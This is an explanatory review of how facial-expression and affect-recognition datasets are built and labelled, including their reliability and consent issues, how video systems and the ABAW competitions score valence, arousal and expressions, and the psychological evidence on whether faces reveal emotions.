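2. They played it again while moving a joystick up or down, and software recorded the position as a value between −1 and +1. They traced valence and arousal separately.
3. They watched all the videos once more and corrected their traces.
4. Two further people watched every video and picked the two to four traces that they thought described it best.
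5. The average of the chosen traces became the label.

The average correlation between annotators was 0.47 for valence and 0.46 for arousal. Among the chosen traces it was 0.71 and 0.70, which Kollias and colleagues take as evidence that the selection worked. But removing traces that differ from the others tends to raise agreement whether or not the remaining ones are accurate.

They could also have averaged all six. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average from the number of raters, N, and the mean correlation between them, p:

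reliability = Np / (1 + (N − 1)p)

With six raters and a correlation of 0.47, the reliability of the average is 2.82/3.35, or about 0.84. Averaging all six traces would have been fairly reliable without discarding anyone's judgement, provided that the annotators' errors were independent. They may not have been, since all the annotators were computer scientists working on face analysis. Averaging does seem to help models. One network reached a concordance correlation of 0.51 for valence with averaged labels and 0.39 with one annotator's labels.

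Watching the whole video first also affects what the labels mean, because an annotator who knows that a prank is coming may rate the victim's face differently from someone who sees only the face. A model that receives only cropped faces has to reproduce judgements that people made with more information.

Kollias and Zafeiriou (2018), in *A Multi-Task Learning & Generation Framework*, had three annotators relabel parts of Aff-Wild, some for eight action units and some for the six basic emotions plus neutral. They say these textbook expressions were not very common in the videos. Even in the 55 videos they selected for these labels, only 115,640 of 288,000 frames received one of the seven. They kept a label only when all three annotators agreed. As with GENKI's "unclear" faces, this makes the labels cleaner but the remaining task easier than it would be in real use. The larger Aff-Wild2 combines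 all three types of label. *ARPGNet* (2025) gives its size as 458 people and 2,813,201 frames, again from YouTube.

### Recording viewers who agreed to it

To collect the *Affectiva-MIT Facial Expression Dataset (AM-FED)*, McDuff, El Kaliouby and colleagues (2013) invited website visitors to watch up to three amusing Super Bowl commercials while their webcams recorded them. Viewers first had to grant access to the camera and allow MIT and the company Affectiva to use the video for internal research. They could separately choose whether to share it with other researchers. Anyone who stopped partway had their video deleted immediately.

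The site collected 6,729 videos from 5,268 people, but viewers agreed to wider sharing for only 489 of them (7.3%). The team released 242 of these because coding takes a lot of work. At least three coders with FACS training labelled each of the 168,359 frames. They marked smiles separately from AU12, the raising of the lip corners, because this also happens in a grimace.

The collection contains mostly expressions that funny commercials provoke. A majority of coders saw a smile in 22% of frames, a lowered brow in 1.4%, and pulled-down lip corners in a single frame. Pairs of coders gave the same answer 98% of the time on average, but the rarity of some movements makes this figure less impressive, since two coders who never marked a rare movement would agree almost perfectly. The researchers first measured agreement with Spearman-Brown reliability, weighted towards videos in which the movement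 appeared. They added the percentage because the reliability measure does not count agreement that a movement is absent.

After each commercial, viewers could say whether they liked it, had seen it before and would watch it again. Datasets in this field rarely include answers from the person on camera. But these answers are about the commercial rather than the viewer's feelings, since someone can like a touching film that makes them sad. A later release, *AM-FED+*, has 1,044 videos, 545 of them fully coded.

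### CelebA's "smiling" tag

CelebA, the collection of celebrity photos used to train SmileNet, has about 200,000 images, each labelled yes or no for 40 attributes such as "eyeglasses", "no beard" and "smiling". It has no emotion labels. *MAAD-Face* (2020) checked CelebA's labels manually and found 85% correct.

The quality of CelebA's labels varies greatly between attributes. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people label images independently. The two agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes, and on "high cheekbones" they agreed little more often than chance. The researchers also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate images in CelebA. The two copies had contradictory labels in 10 to 860 of these pairs, depending on the attribute.

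"Mouth slightly open" is a useful comparison for smiling because it also describes a visible position of the mouth. About 20% of its "yes" labels were wrong, compared with about 2% of its "no" labels. After Wu and colleagues corrected the labels, a model trained on them was more accurate than any previously reported.

*Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) examined five tags, including "smiling", and estimated that about 15% of images had a mistake in at least one of them. This isn't an error rate for smiles, because many images were wrongly missing the "no beard" tag.

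The main collections compare as follows:

| Dataset | Size | Source | Labels | Annotators | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | about 1 million images, 450,000 labelled by hand | web search | emotion category, valence, arousal | 12 in total, usually 1 per image | none described |
| FER2013 | 35,887 images | web search | emotion category | search word, checked by people | none described |
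| RAF-DB | 29,672 images | web search | single or compound emotion | 40 | none described |
| CelebA | about 200,000 images | photographs of celebrities | 40 attributes, including "smiling" | not published | none described |
| AFEW | 1,809 clips | films and some television | emotion category | 3 | actors agreed to the film |
| AFEW-VA | 600 clips | films | valence, arousal | 2, working together | actors agreed to the film |
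| Aff-Wild | 298 videos | YouTube | valence, arousal | 6, plus 2 who selected | open licence or the video maker's approval |
| AM-FED | 242 videos | viewers' webcams | action units, smile, liking | at least 3 per frame | from each viewer |

### How collection shapes the data

Searching for images by emotion favours stereotyped faces. AffectNet rated a search phrase as good if many of its results visibly showed the intended emotion. A woman who is delighted but keeps a straight face is unlikely to turn up under "joyful girl", and if she does, an annotator will probably label her neutral. Such a collection therefore can't be used to estimate how often happy people smile, or how often smiling people are happy. AffectNet also removed stock-photo sites, but Khan and Stinson still judged nearly half of their AffectNet sample to be posed.

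Some collections assign emotion labels by rule. EmotioNet contains a million web images, and software coded the action units in 900,000 of them. Mollahosseini and colleagues explain that its makers then translated combinations of action units into emotions. They labelled a face with AU12, parted lips and raised brows "happily surprised". A model that reproduces this label has learned the rule, so its accuracy is not evidence that the rule is true.

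Happy faces also greatly outnumber the others. AffectNet's annotators labelled 146,198 faces happy and 8,191 fearful, a ratio of about 18 to 1. Among faces with one of the eight expression labels, a program that labelled every face happy would be right 46% of the time. On AffectNet's validation set, which has 500 images per category, it would be right 12.5% of the time. Developers can compensate by repeating images of the rarer expressions or by penalising mistakes on them more heavily, but neither method adds new examples of fear.

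These proportions depend on what people publish and what search engines return. A camera above a shop till would record different proportions, and most of the faces may be neutral. A model trained on the web's larger share of happy faces may then label too many of the shop's faces as happy.

Nearly all the emotion labels record what an observer perceived, whether the faces were acted, filmed or scraped from the web. Some datasets include the person's own ratings, but they tend to be small and come from laboratories. In DEAP, 32 people rated their responses to music videos, and in RECOLA, 46 people reported their valence and arousal before and after a task done by video call. In *Learning Grimaces by Watching TV*, Albanie and Vedaldi (2016) trained models to predict events in television programmes from the faces of people reacting to them, using the situation rather than an observer's opinion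 as ground truth.

### Consent, copyright and withdrawal

AffectNet's published procedure involved searching for images by phrase, downloading them and annotating them, with no step for asking permission from the people in the photographs. Its makers said they would share the cropped faces with other researchers. Someone who posted a holiday picture may therefore have had their face labeled "happy" or "contempt" without knowing it.

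Aff-Wild was collected with more care. An ethics committee at Imperial College approved the collection, most of the videos had Creative Commons licences, and the researchers asked the creators of the others for permission. But a creator's licence covers only the copyright in a video. If a man films a prank on his sister and uploads it, his licence doesn't show that she agreed to have her emotions rated. Similarly, film actors did not agree to be in a training set when they agreed to appear in a film.

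Some providers limit how others may use their data. iBUG offers the *AFEW-VA Database for Valence and Arousal Estimation In-The-Wild* for research only, and Affectiva restricts AM-FED to non-commercial research. Such terms can keep a collection out of commercial products, but they don't make up for a lack of consent from the people shown.

Withdrawing from a dataset is even harder. AM-FED's viewers could have their video erased by leaving before the end. But once a collection is public, other laboratories hold copies, and deleting a photograph from a personal website does not delete the crops made from it. People also can't ask to be removed from a dataset unless they know they are in it. Asking for consent first avoids much of this but keeps the collection small. AM-FED could share only about one video in fourteen.

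### What newer datasets change

Much current work still uses the old datasets. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a review, describes the standard test for new methods as data collected outside the laboratory, much of it scraped from the internet. *OpenAHBU* (2026), a toolkit for analysing facial behaviour, includes FER+, stills from AFEW, and ExpW, another set of web images, among its datasets.

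One new approach is to recruit people and ask them what they mean by their expressions. For *Chehre*, 203 participants filmed themselves acting out 40 emojis and described in their own words what each emoji meant to them. The researchers kept 2,400 videos. This method avoids scraping, covers far more than six emotions, and records the performer's intention as well as the viewers' opinions. But the expressions are posed, and the performers were students at one university, three quarters of them women, with an average age of 20.

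Other researchers generate faces by computer, and *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) lists privacy, consent and demographic imbalance as reasons. Many synthetic collections were used for face recognition and had few expressions. *GenEAva* (2025) offers 135 fine-grained expressions, while earlier synthetic work on expressions covered only the basic six.

The appeal of synthetic faces is clearest in pain research, where images of patients are scarce and sensitive. *SynPAIN* (2025) used commercial image generators to make faces with and without pain expressions for less than $800, and found that adding them to real training data helped. *Pain in 3D* (Lin, Mehraban and colleagues, 2025) generated 82,500 images of 2,500 invented people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Its software sets the action units and then draws the face, so the movement labels don't depend on coders who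 might disagree.

Synthetic faces can correct imbalance in datasets and supply as many labels for facial movements as needed. They only partly solve the problem of consent, because the generators were themselves trained on pictures of real people. *SynthFaces* (2026), a collection balanced by demographic group, warns of its dependence on earlier models that may be biased, and of subtle flaws that real photographs lack. It was tested on tasks such as face recognition, not on expressions.

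Some synthetic datasets are also built from existing photographs. *Enhancing Facial Expression Recognition in Head-Mounted Displays with Synthetic Data* describes a system for recognising the expressions of people wearing virtual-reality headsets. Its developers took 1,000 AffectNet images from each of seven categories and generated the views of those faces that a headset's cameras would capture. The resulting classes are equal in size, but the set still relies on AffectNet's scraped photographs and on its labels, most of which came from a single annotator.

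Generated faces cannot supply the missing self-reports, because there is no person to ask how they feel. A label such as "happy" can only describe the instruction used to generate the face or the impression it makes on a viewer.

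## How do systems estimate expression and affect from video?

A photograph can mislead because it captures a face at one instant. If a camera photographs a cashier as she says "three", the vowel stretches her lips into what may look like a smile. A video also shows what her lips did just before and after. Video systems use this extra evidence and usually produce an estimate for every frame, so their output is a curve over time.

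Most of them follow the same steps:

1. A detector finds the face in each frame, and the software links these detections into a track that follows one person.
2. The software crops each face and often aligns it, as smile detectors for photographs do.
3. A neural network turns each cropped face into a list of numbers, called features.
4. A second network combines the features of neighbouring frames to model change over time.
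5. A final layer gives an answer for each frame.

A system may output an expression category such as "happy", a yes or no for each of several action units, or two numbers for valence and arousal. The categories are mutually exclusive, but a face can show many action units at once.

The first step, finding and following each face, is difficult because people turn away, cover their faces and walk in front of each other. When Kollias and colleagues prepared Aff-Wild, their collection of YouTube reaction videos, they removed frames in which the software had missed or misplaced the face. For the prize-winning system described in *Team RAS in 10th ABAW Competition*, Ryumina, Axyonov and colleagues (2026) deleted by hand tracks that had jumped to a different person. Nobody makes these corrections for a camera above a till, so a product may well score lower than the published systems.

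### AffWildNet, an early example

Kollias and colleagues published the network AffWildNet along with their dataset. It begins with the convolutional layers of VGG-Face, the face-recognition network that Guo and colleagues also reused for smile detection. A layer of 4,096 units then takes in both the output of these layers and the positions of 68 landmarks, which are points on features such as the eyes and mouth.

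Two recurrent layers of 128 units each come next. A recurrent layer updates a summary of earlier frames with each new one, so the network can treat stretched lips differently in the middle of a sentence than after a long silence. The last layer outputs valence and arousal. The researchers trained all these layers together on runs of 80 frames.

They also copied short stretches of video that showed rarer states, such as unpleasant and calm, to make the training set more balanced. Even then, 43% of it had positive valence and positive arousal.

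### Measuring agreement between two curves

The usual score for valence and arousal is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). If x is the ground truth and y the prediction, then

CCC = 2·cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean x − mean y)²)

Suppose the true valence has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and every prediction is exactly half the true value. The predictions then have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The variances are 0.16 and 0.04, and the covariance is 0.08, so

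CCC = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.79

The ordinary correlation is 1 because the two curves rise and fall together perfectly. The CCC is lower because the predictions vary less than the true values. It also falls if the predictions are too high or too low on average. Predictions that copy the true curve but are always 0.3 too high have a CCC of 0.32/0.41, or about 0.78.

The choice of score affects how developers should train a network. Many networks learn by minimising the average squared error, which favours predictions that vary less than the true values. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the network's predictions have the right mean but can achieve a correlation of at most 0.5. The network minimises squared error when its predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives a squared error of 0.12 and a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of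 0.40. Increasing the predictions' standard deviation to 0.4 raises the squared error to 0.16, but it also raises the CCC to 0.50.

Kollias and colleagues therefore trained AffWildNet to minimise 1 minus the average CCC for valence and arousal. The teams in a 2017 competition on the same data had trained on squared error. The table gives the CCCs between predictions and observers' average ratings on the test videos.

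| System | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Best 2017 competition entry | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| VGG-Face, no landmarks or recurrent layers | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| VGG-Face with landmarks | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| AffWildNet (landmarks and recurrent layers) | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Landmarks helped mainly with valence, while the recurrent layers helped more with arousal, which makes sense if raters judge arousal partly from how much and how quickly a face moves. AffWildNet also had a lower average squared error than the best 2017 entry (0.07 compared with 0.11), so training on the competition's own metric can't explain its whole lead over the 2017 entries.

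The figure of 0.57 is probably a little too high, because the researchers appear to have compared versions of the model on the test videos, which favours whichever version happens to suit those videos. With 100 or 150 units in each recurrent layer instead of 128, the CCC for valence was only 0.50 or 0.51.

They also adapted the network to sort AFEW's film clips into seven categories. It matched the annotators' labels for 45% of the validation clips overall. It recognised 75% of happy clips and 71% of sad ones, but only 5% of disgust clips and 2% of fear clips.

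### Competition results in 2025 and 2026

The 2017 competition grew into a series called Affective Behavior Analysis in-the-wild (ABAW). Its three core tasks use Aff-Wild2, an enlarged version of Aff-Wild. Organisers withhold the test labels, and nobody in the test videos appears in the training set. Each team may submit up to five sets of predictions.

*From Affect to Complex Behavior* (Kollias, Tzirakis and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the tenth edition, held at the CVPR conference in June 2026. The table leaves out a sixth task, violence detection. All scores come from the test sets.

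| Task | Metric | Baseline | Winner | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence and arousal | mean CCC | 0.20 | 0.62 | ratings by four experts |
| Expression, eight categories | macro F1 | 0.225 | 0.391 | labels by seven experts |
| Twelve action units | mean F1 | 0.365 | 0.51 | coded movement, partly by software |
| Intensity of six emotions in people imitating a video | mean correlation | 0.29 | 0.708 | participants' own ratings |
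| Ambivalence or hesitancy | macro F1 | 0.34 | 0.73 | experts' annotations |

The numbers in different rows aren't comparable, and none of them is a percentage of correct answers. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The expression labels include 245,031 happy frames and only 19,830 fearful ones, but a system that never detects fear still loses an eighth of the available score. A program that labelled every frame "other", the most common label, would score about 0.06 on this mix of frames. The winner scored 0.391, which is far better but still leaves many errors.

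The action-unit scores have a different weakness. People and software produced the action-unit labels together, so a model may score higher by reproducing the labeling software's mistakes.

ABAW ran twice in 2025, at CVPR and later at ICCV. Yu, Wang and colleagues won the valence-arousal task at CVPR with a system that combined facial features with two kinds of audio features (*Interactive Multimodal Framework with Temporal Modeling for Emotion Recognition*, 2025). *Mamba-VA* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes another entrant, which had test CCCs of 0.504 for valence and 0.412 for arousal against observers' ratings, an average of 0.46. According to ABAW, Team EmoDX won the same task at ICCV and came second in 2026 with 0.58.

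Savchenko (2025) won that year's expression recognition task with the approach in *Leveraging Lightweight Facial Models and Textual Modality in Audio-visual Emotional Understanding in-the-Wild*, and also won the ambivalence task. The 2025 ambivalence scores aren't comparable with those in the table, because ABAW (2025) used a smaller collection and scored individual frames rather than whole videos.

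Small models remain competitive at recognising expressions. The 2026 runner-up, described in *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition* (2026), scored 0.386, almost the same as the winner. It uses a compact network already trained on facial emotions. When the network's confidence in a frame's prediction is high, the system keeps that prediction. Otherwise, it passes the features to a small classifier trained on Aff-Wild2.

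In the eleventh edition, at the ECCV conference in 2026, entrants had to build one system that could do all three core tasks on selected still frames. ABAW (2026) defines the score as the sum of the mean CCC and the two average F1 scores, so the maximum is 3. The baseline scored 0.45 on the validation set.

### What do voice, body and context add?

A smile can accompany a cheerful greeting or a weary sigh, and a face-only system lacks the audio to tell them apart. Nearly all the leading entries of 2026 therefore combine the face with other evidence. The valence-arousal winner, by Ryumina and colleagues, has three branches.

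In the first branch, a compact network trained on ten collections of emotional faces converts each cropped face image into 256 numbers. A transformer, a type of network that can relate any frame in a sequence to any other, then processes these numbers in windows of 400 frames. If the detector finds no face in a frame, the software uses the features of the nearest frame that has one.

The second branch analyses the voice in four-second segments. The soundtrack of a reaction video is often noisy, and some of the sound may come from the film the person is watching. The software therefore checks whether the person's mouth is opening, and drops segments that probably contain no speech. The researchers acknowledge that this test is rough.

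The third branch covers behaviour and surroundings. It uses Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a general-purpose vision-language model, which accepts both images and text. For each segment, the model receives 16 frames and a prompt to describe the person's valence and arousal from their face, posture, gestures and setting. The team takes numbers from the model's last hidden layer, rather than the written description, and feeds them to another network that tracks how they change.

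The system then combines the branches. In one version, relevant information from each branch is fed into each of the others, which gives six pairings. Another network weights the six results from moment to moment, so voice can count for more when it is informative. Another version combines face and behaviour frame by frame and uses voice only as context.

The researchers measured what each branch contributed. All figures are CCCs against observers' ratings, and the researchers tuned their models on the development videos.

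| Evidence used | Valence, development | Arousal, development | Mean, development | Mean, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Voice | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.40 | not reported |
| Behaviour and surroundings | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.54 | not reported |
| Face and voice | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| All three, weighted pairings | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| All three, voice as background | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

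The face is the best single source, and adding voice and a vision-language model that covers behaviour and surroundings raises the test score from 0.54 to 0.62. On the development videos, voice improved valence estimates the most, while behaviour and surroundings improved arousal estimates but made valence estimates slightly worse. The sources overlap because the frames given to the vision-language model also show the face.

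Giving a model extra evidence, such as sound, can raise these scores without making it better at inferring what the person feels. Aff-Wild's annotators watched whole videos rather than cropped faces. If an annotator hears laughter and pushes the joystick up, a model that uses the soundtrack will match that rating better, whether or not the person on screen is enjoying herself.

Evidence beyond the face helped more in the imitation task, in which participants watched a short "seed" video of someone expressing an emotion and imitated it on their webcams. The baseline correlation was 0.13 from the face alone, 0.27 from sound alone and 0.29 from both. The winning system, which also used the words people spoke, scored 0.708. Its networks were also more sophisticated, so the gain can't be attributed to the words alone. The words may have helped partly because people who imitate the same video tend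 to repeat the same words, which would let a model identify the video.

It is also unclear what this score measures, because sources differ on what participants rated. According to Kollias and colleagues' overview, they rated their own mimicry. According to the competition's website, ABAW (2026), they rated the intensity of emotion in the seed video. According to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *First Place in the CVPR 2025 Affective Behavior Analysis In-The-Wild Competition* (2025), they rated the emotions they felt. The ground truth is a self-report of emotion only if this last account is correct. It is a judgement of a performance if the first is correct, and of somebody else's face if the second is.

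The Munich team won this task in 2025. The highest 2025 test score that Huang (2026) lists is 0.719, slightly above the 2026 winner's, so there was no clear progress in a year.

### Can general-purpose models do the job?

A vision-language model can answer questions about a face without training on emotion datasets, an approach called zero-shot. Developers would then need labelled faces only to check the answers.

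ABAW's organisers used this approach as the baseline for recognising ambivalence or hesitancy. In the recordings, 300 people in Canada answered questions designed to bring out mixed feelings about changing their behaviour, and experts marked where ambivalence or hesitancy appeared. The organisers gave the videos, without sound, to the model Video-LLaVA with a simple prompt, and it achieved a macro F1 of 0.34 on the private test set. Of the 525 test videos, 318 contained ambivalence or hesitancy, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored about 0.38.

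This is a weak test of what general-purpose models can do, because hesitation is often audible and Video-LLaVA is an early model. The Lenovo PCIE team built its entry around a newer model, Qwen3-Omni, and scored 0.67. It came fourth, behind three systems that combined several specialised networks and scored between 0.71 and 0.73. These scores measure agreement with the experts' annotations, not with what the speakers said they felt.

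Ryumina and colleagues' experiments show that the prompt can affect results even when the model's reply isn't used. Using features only from the part of Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct that represents the video gave a CCC of 0.25 for valence and 0.55 for arousal. Features that also reflected the prompt raised these to 0.43 and 0.65. Asking about affect seems to make the model represent relevant information more clearly. But the network that processed the features had 12 layers in the second test and only four in the first, which may account for part of the gain.

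The same team won ABAW's 2025 task on compound expressions, such as "happily surprised", at ICCV. That year it also published a zero-shot method for recognising such expressions with off-the-shelf vision-language models. In its 2026 valence-arousal system, however, the specialised face network was the strongest branch, with a mean CCC of 0.62 on the development videos, compared with 0.54 for the branch using Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct. That model has only about four billion parameters, so this result doesn't show how the largest current models would perform.

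### How do the systems compare with people?

Aff-Wild's annotations allow a rough comparison. The average correlation between two annotators was 0.47 for valence. One annotator should agree better with the average of the other five. If all six are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the expected correlation is

0.47 / √((1 + 4 × 0.47) / 5) ≈ 0.62

A CCC can't be higher than the correlation, so a typical annotator would score at most about 0.62 for valence against the others. AffWildNet's 0.57 is close to that. For arousal, the annotator's limit is 0.61, well above AffWildNet's 0.43. The comparison is approximate because the final labels averaged two to four selected traces and the annotators' correlations are averages over separate videos.

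Researchers can also test people and software on the same task. Keinert, Pistrosch and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition of 16 Distinct Emotions From Smartphone Videos*, compared machine learning with human performance on 16 emotions instead of the usual six. Random guessing among 16 equally common emotions would be right about 6% of the time, compared with 17% for six, so accuracies from the two kinds of test can't be compared directly.

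In any such contest, it also matters whether the correct answers are the emotions that people acted out or the ones they reported feeling.

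## Do facial movements reveal which emotion a person feels?

Software trained on observers' labels learns, at best, which emotion other people see in a face. It can identify what the person feels only if particular emotions regularly come with particular facial movements. Psychologists have argued for about half a century over how consistently they do. Much of the argument is about the scowl, the supposed expression of anger.

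### The case for characteristic expressions

The best-known theory, the basic-emotion view associated with Paul Ekman, holds that a few emotions evolved and that each has its own pattern of facial movement, which signals the emotion to others. According to van Heijst (2023), theorists agree on at least five: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust. The pattern for anger is lowered brows, raised upper eyelids, tightened lids and tightened lips (action units 4, 5, 7 and 23).

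The theory allows some variation, so an angry person might also open her mouth or leave her brows still. Supporters attribute larger departures, such as smiling while angry, to separate processes: social rules about what to show, deliberate suppression, or local "dialects" of expression. But they expect the core pattern to appear often enough in anger, and rarely enough otherwise, for an observer to recognise the emotion from it.

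Most of the evidence comes from showing people photographs of posed faces and asking them to choose an emotion word. People in many countries choose the predicted word more often than they would by guessing. Ekman also worked with the Fore of Papua New Guinea, who had little contact with Western culture. He read them short emotional stories and asked them to show how their faces would look. Thirty-four American students then watched videotapes of nine Fore people and chose among six emotion words. They picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger, 46% for disgust, 27% for surprise and 18% for fear. Guessing would give 17%.

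Two more recent studies asked students to pose the faces they believe they make when they feel different emotions. One compared Canada with Gabon, and the other compared China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States. In both, the poses for anger, fear and surprise were fairly similar across countries and fairly close to the predicted patterns.

These results are evidence that people share ideas about expressions. A student who can pose an angry face knows what anger is supposed to look like, but she may not make that face when she is angry. Supporters of the theory have sometimes defended this narrower claim. When the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett attacked the theory in the *New York Times*, the Berkeley psychologist Keltner co-wrote a reply defending the view that people's interpretations of expressions are universal. *From seeing to showing*, a review of research on producing expressions,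 suggests that the theory's early dominance may have helped focus the field on how people perceive faces.

The evidence on perception has also weakened. Ekman had photographed the Fore in daily life and labelled each picture with an emotion based on what he knew of the situation. When researchers showed these photographs to Trobriand Islanders, also of Papua New Guinea, the islanders chose his labels no more often than chance. Penn State's *Chapter 9*, a textbook chapter on anger, describes a study in which only 18–26% of Mwani children picked the scowl as the angry face. In another study, American participants grouped scowling faces together, while Himba participants sometimes grouped them with wrinkled noses, pouts or neutral faces. The Himba results for fear and joy did fit the theory.

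Agreement also depends on how people give their answers. In industrialised countries, it is moderate to strong when people choose from a list of emotion words, but weak to moderate when they use their own words. A list raises agreement because someone who would have called a scowling man "determined" has to pick the nearest word on the list, which is probably "angry".

### What an app needs to read anger from a scowl

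In a 2019 review, Barrett, Ralph Adolphs, Stacy Marsella, Aleix Martinez and Seth Pollak asked whether the evidence is good enough for the people who use it. Adolphs and Pollak had both relied on posed scowls and gasps in earlier experiments, an approach they and their coauthors call flawed in the review.

An app that detects a scowl and reports anger is making a reverse inference. Barrett and colleagues argue that this is justified only if the link between scowls and anger meets four criteria:

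1. **Reliability.** People usually scowl when they are angry.
2. **Specificity.** People rarely scowl when they are not angry. Scowling from concentration, confusion or indigestion counts against this.
3. **Generalisability.** The same pattern appears in other studies, outside the laboratory and in other cultures.
4. **Validity.** The people whom researchers counted as angry really were angry, according to evidence other than their faces.

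For the first two criteria, the review treats rates of 70–90% as strong support, 40–69% as moderate and 20–39% as weak. It adapted these bands from a 1999 paper that Keltner co-wrote, so they did not come from a critic of the theory.

The hardest thing to establish is whether a facial movement reveals the emotion attributed to it. In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave seven-month-old babies a cookie, then took it away but kept it in sight. The babies scowled, and the researchers concluded that babies of that age could express anger. But they had no separate evidence that the babies were angry rather than confused or generally upset. One of the researchers, Joseph Campos, later concluded with other colleagues that such movements accompany distress in general. In a more extreme case, researchers described the knitted brows of 20-week-old fetuses as expressions of distress, although the ultrasound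 scans were brief and painless and the mothers were resting.

Adults can report how they feel, but there is no bodily test for an emotion such as anger. Every study of faces and emotions therefore measures agreement with someone's judgement, whether the participant's, an observer's or the researcher's.

### Why beating chance is not enough

Many studies test only whether a facial movement occurs with an emotion more often than expected by chance. A movement can easily meet this standard and still be a poor basis for judging what an individual feels.

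Suppose a camera records customers at a till 1,000 times, and they are angry in 40 of the recordings. They scowl in 25% of the angry recordings and 5% of the others. The 25% is one published estimate of how often angry people scowl, and the other numbers are invented.

| | Scowling | Not scowling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Not angry | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 58 | 942 | 1,000 |

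Customers are five times as likely to scowl when angry, far more than chance would produce in a sample this large. But only 10 of the 58 scowls come from angry customers, so

p(anger | scowl) = 10 / 58 ≈ 17%

An app that reported anger at every scowl would be wrong about five times in six and would miss 30 of the 40 angry customers.

Better specificity would help more than better reliability. If customers scowled on 90% of angry occasions, there would be 36 true alarms and 48 false ones, so p(anger | scowl) would be only 43%. With the original 25% reliability, cutting scowls on other occasions from 5% to 1% would raise p(anger | scowl) to 51%.

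The setting matters even more to what an observer should conclude from a scowl. At a complaints desk where half the customers are angry, the original rates of 25% and 5% would make p(anger | scowl) 83%.

Nobody can do this calculation properly for real scowls, because most published studies don't report how often people make the predicted face without feeling the emotion. Barrett and colleagues therefore list the specificity of adults' spontaneous expressions as "unknown".

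### How often do emotions produce the predicted face?

In a typical experiment, participants see a film clip, picture or event that should provoke an emotion. They rate how they feel, and coders check their faces for the predicted movements. Durán, Reisenzein and Fernández-Dols combined the results of 37 such articles in 2017. For every emotion except fear, participants made the predicted movements more often than chance, but less than half the time.

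Durán and Fernández-Dols then expanded the analysis to 131 results from 76 studies, with 4,487 participants. They later separated complete expressions from partial ones in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021).

| Analysis | Measure | Average | Range across emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded (2018) | how often the face appeared during the emotion | .22 | .11 to .35 |
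| Expanded (2018) | correlation between expression and emotion | .31 | .06 to .45 |
| Published (2021) | how often the complete expression appeared | .13 | not given |
| Published (2021) | the same, counting partial expressions | .23 | not given |
| Published (2021) | correlation between intensity of expression and of reported emotion | .30 | not given |

By the strictest count, the complete predicted expression appeared in only about one in eight emotional episodes. Overall, the link between emotion and expression was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Results varied considerably between samples, so an average does not describe every situation.

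Published estimates of how often people scowl when angry range from about 25% to about 35%. Barrett gives about 25% in the Association for Psychological Science's announcement of the review, *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30% for adults in urban cultures, and *Darwin Was Wrong*, a popular article, gives about 35%. The last figure includes people who make only some of the movements of a scowl. In the 2021 analysis, counting partial expressions raised the average from .13 to .23.

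The meta-analysis also grew from 47 studies in the accepted manuscript of Barrett and colleagues' review to 76 in the published version, and the highest rate for any emotion rose from .25 to .35. Barrett and colleagues don't link either maximum to anger in the text, so the resemblance to the two scowling figures may be a coincidence. All three figures fall in the "weak" band.

They also all estimate p(scowl | anger), how often angry people scowl, which is easy to confuse with p(anger | scowl), how often scowling people are angry. *What's Not Written on Your Face*, a news item for AI developers, reported that a scowl indicates anger only 30% of the time. The meta-analyses can't support that claim, because they measured only the first probability.

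In a review of laboratory research, Reisenzein (2013) concluded that neither the mildness of laboratory emotions nor people hiding them from the experimenter seems able to explain the mismatch between emotions and facial movements. The review found very little evidence on anger, sadness or fear, so any precise figure for scowling is based on little data. Barrett and colleagues found similarly weak links outside the laboratory, and the results generally did not replicate. They found no studies that measured spontaneous facial movements during emotion in people from small, remote societies.

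### Is a correlation of .30 large or small?

*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published comment on the meta-analysis, accepts its numbers but draws the opposite conclusion. It calculates that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology. Psychologists who take those effects seriously therefore have little reason to dismiss this one.

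That is a fair answer to anyone who claims that faces and feelings are unrelated. It is less help to someone who wants to read one person's face. With a correlation of .30, the best straight-line prediction of how strongly someone feels an emotion has a typical error of

√(1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.95

times the error of ignoring the face and guessing the average. Measuring the expression reduces the error by only about 5%.

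Measurement error probably makes the observed correlation lower than the true one. If coders' measurements have a reliability of .80 and self-reports a reliability of .70 (the second figure is a guess), the underlying correlation would be 0.30/√(0.80 × 0.70), or about 0.40. At that correlation, even a perfect measure of expression would reduce the error in predicting a perfectly measured feeling by only about 8%. A weak correlation may still be useful for comparing the averages of large groups, where individual errors tend to cancel out.

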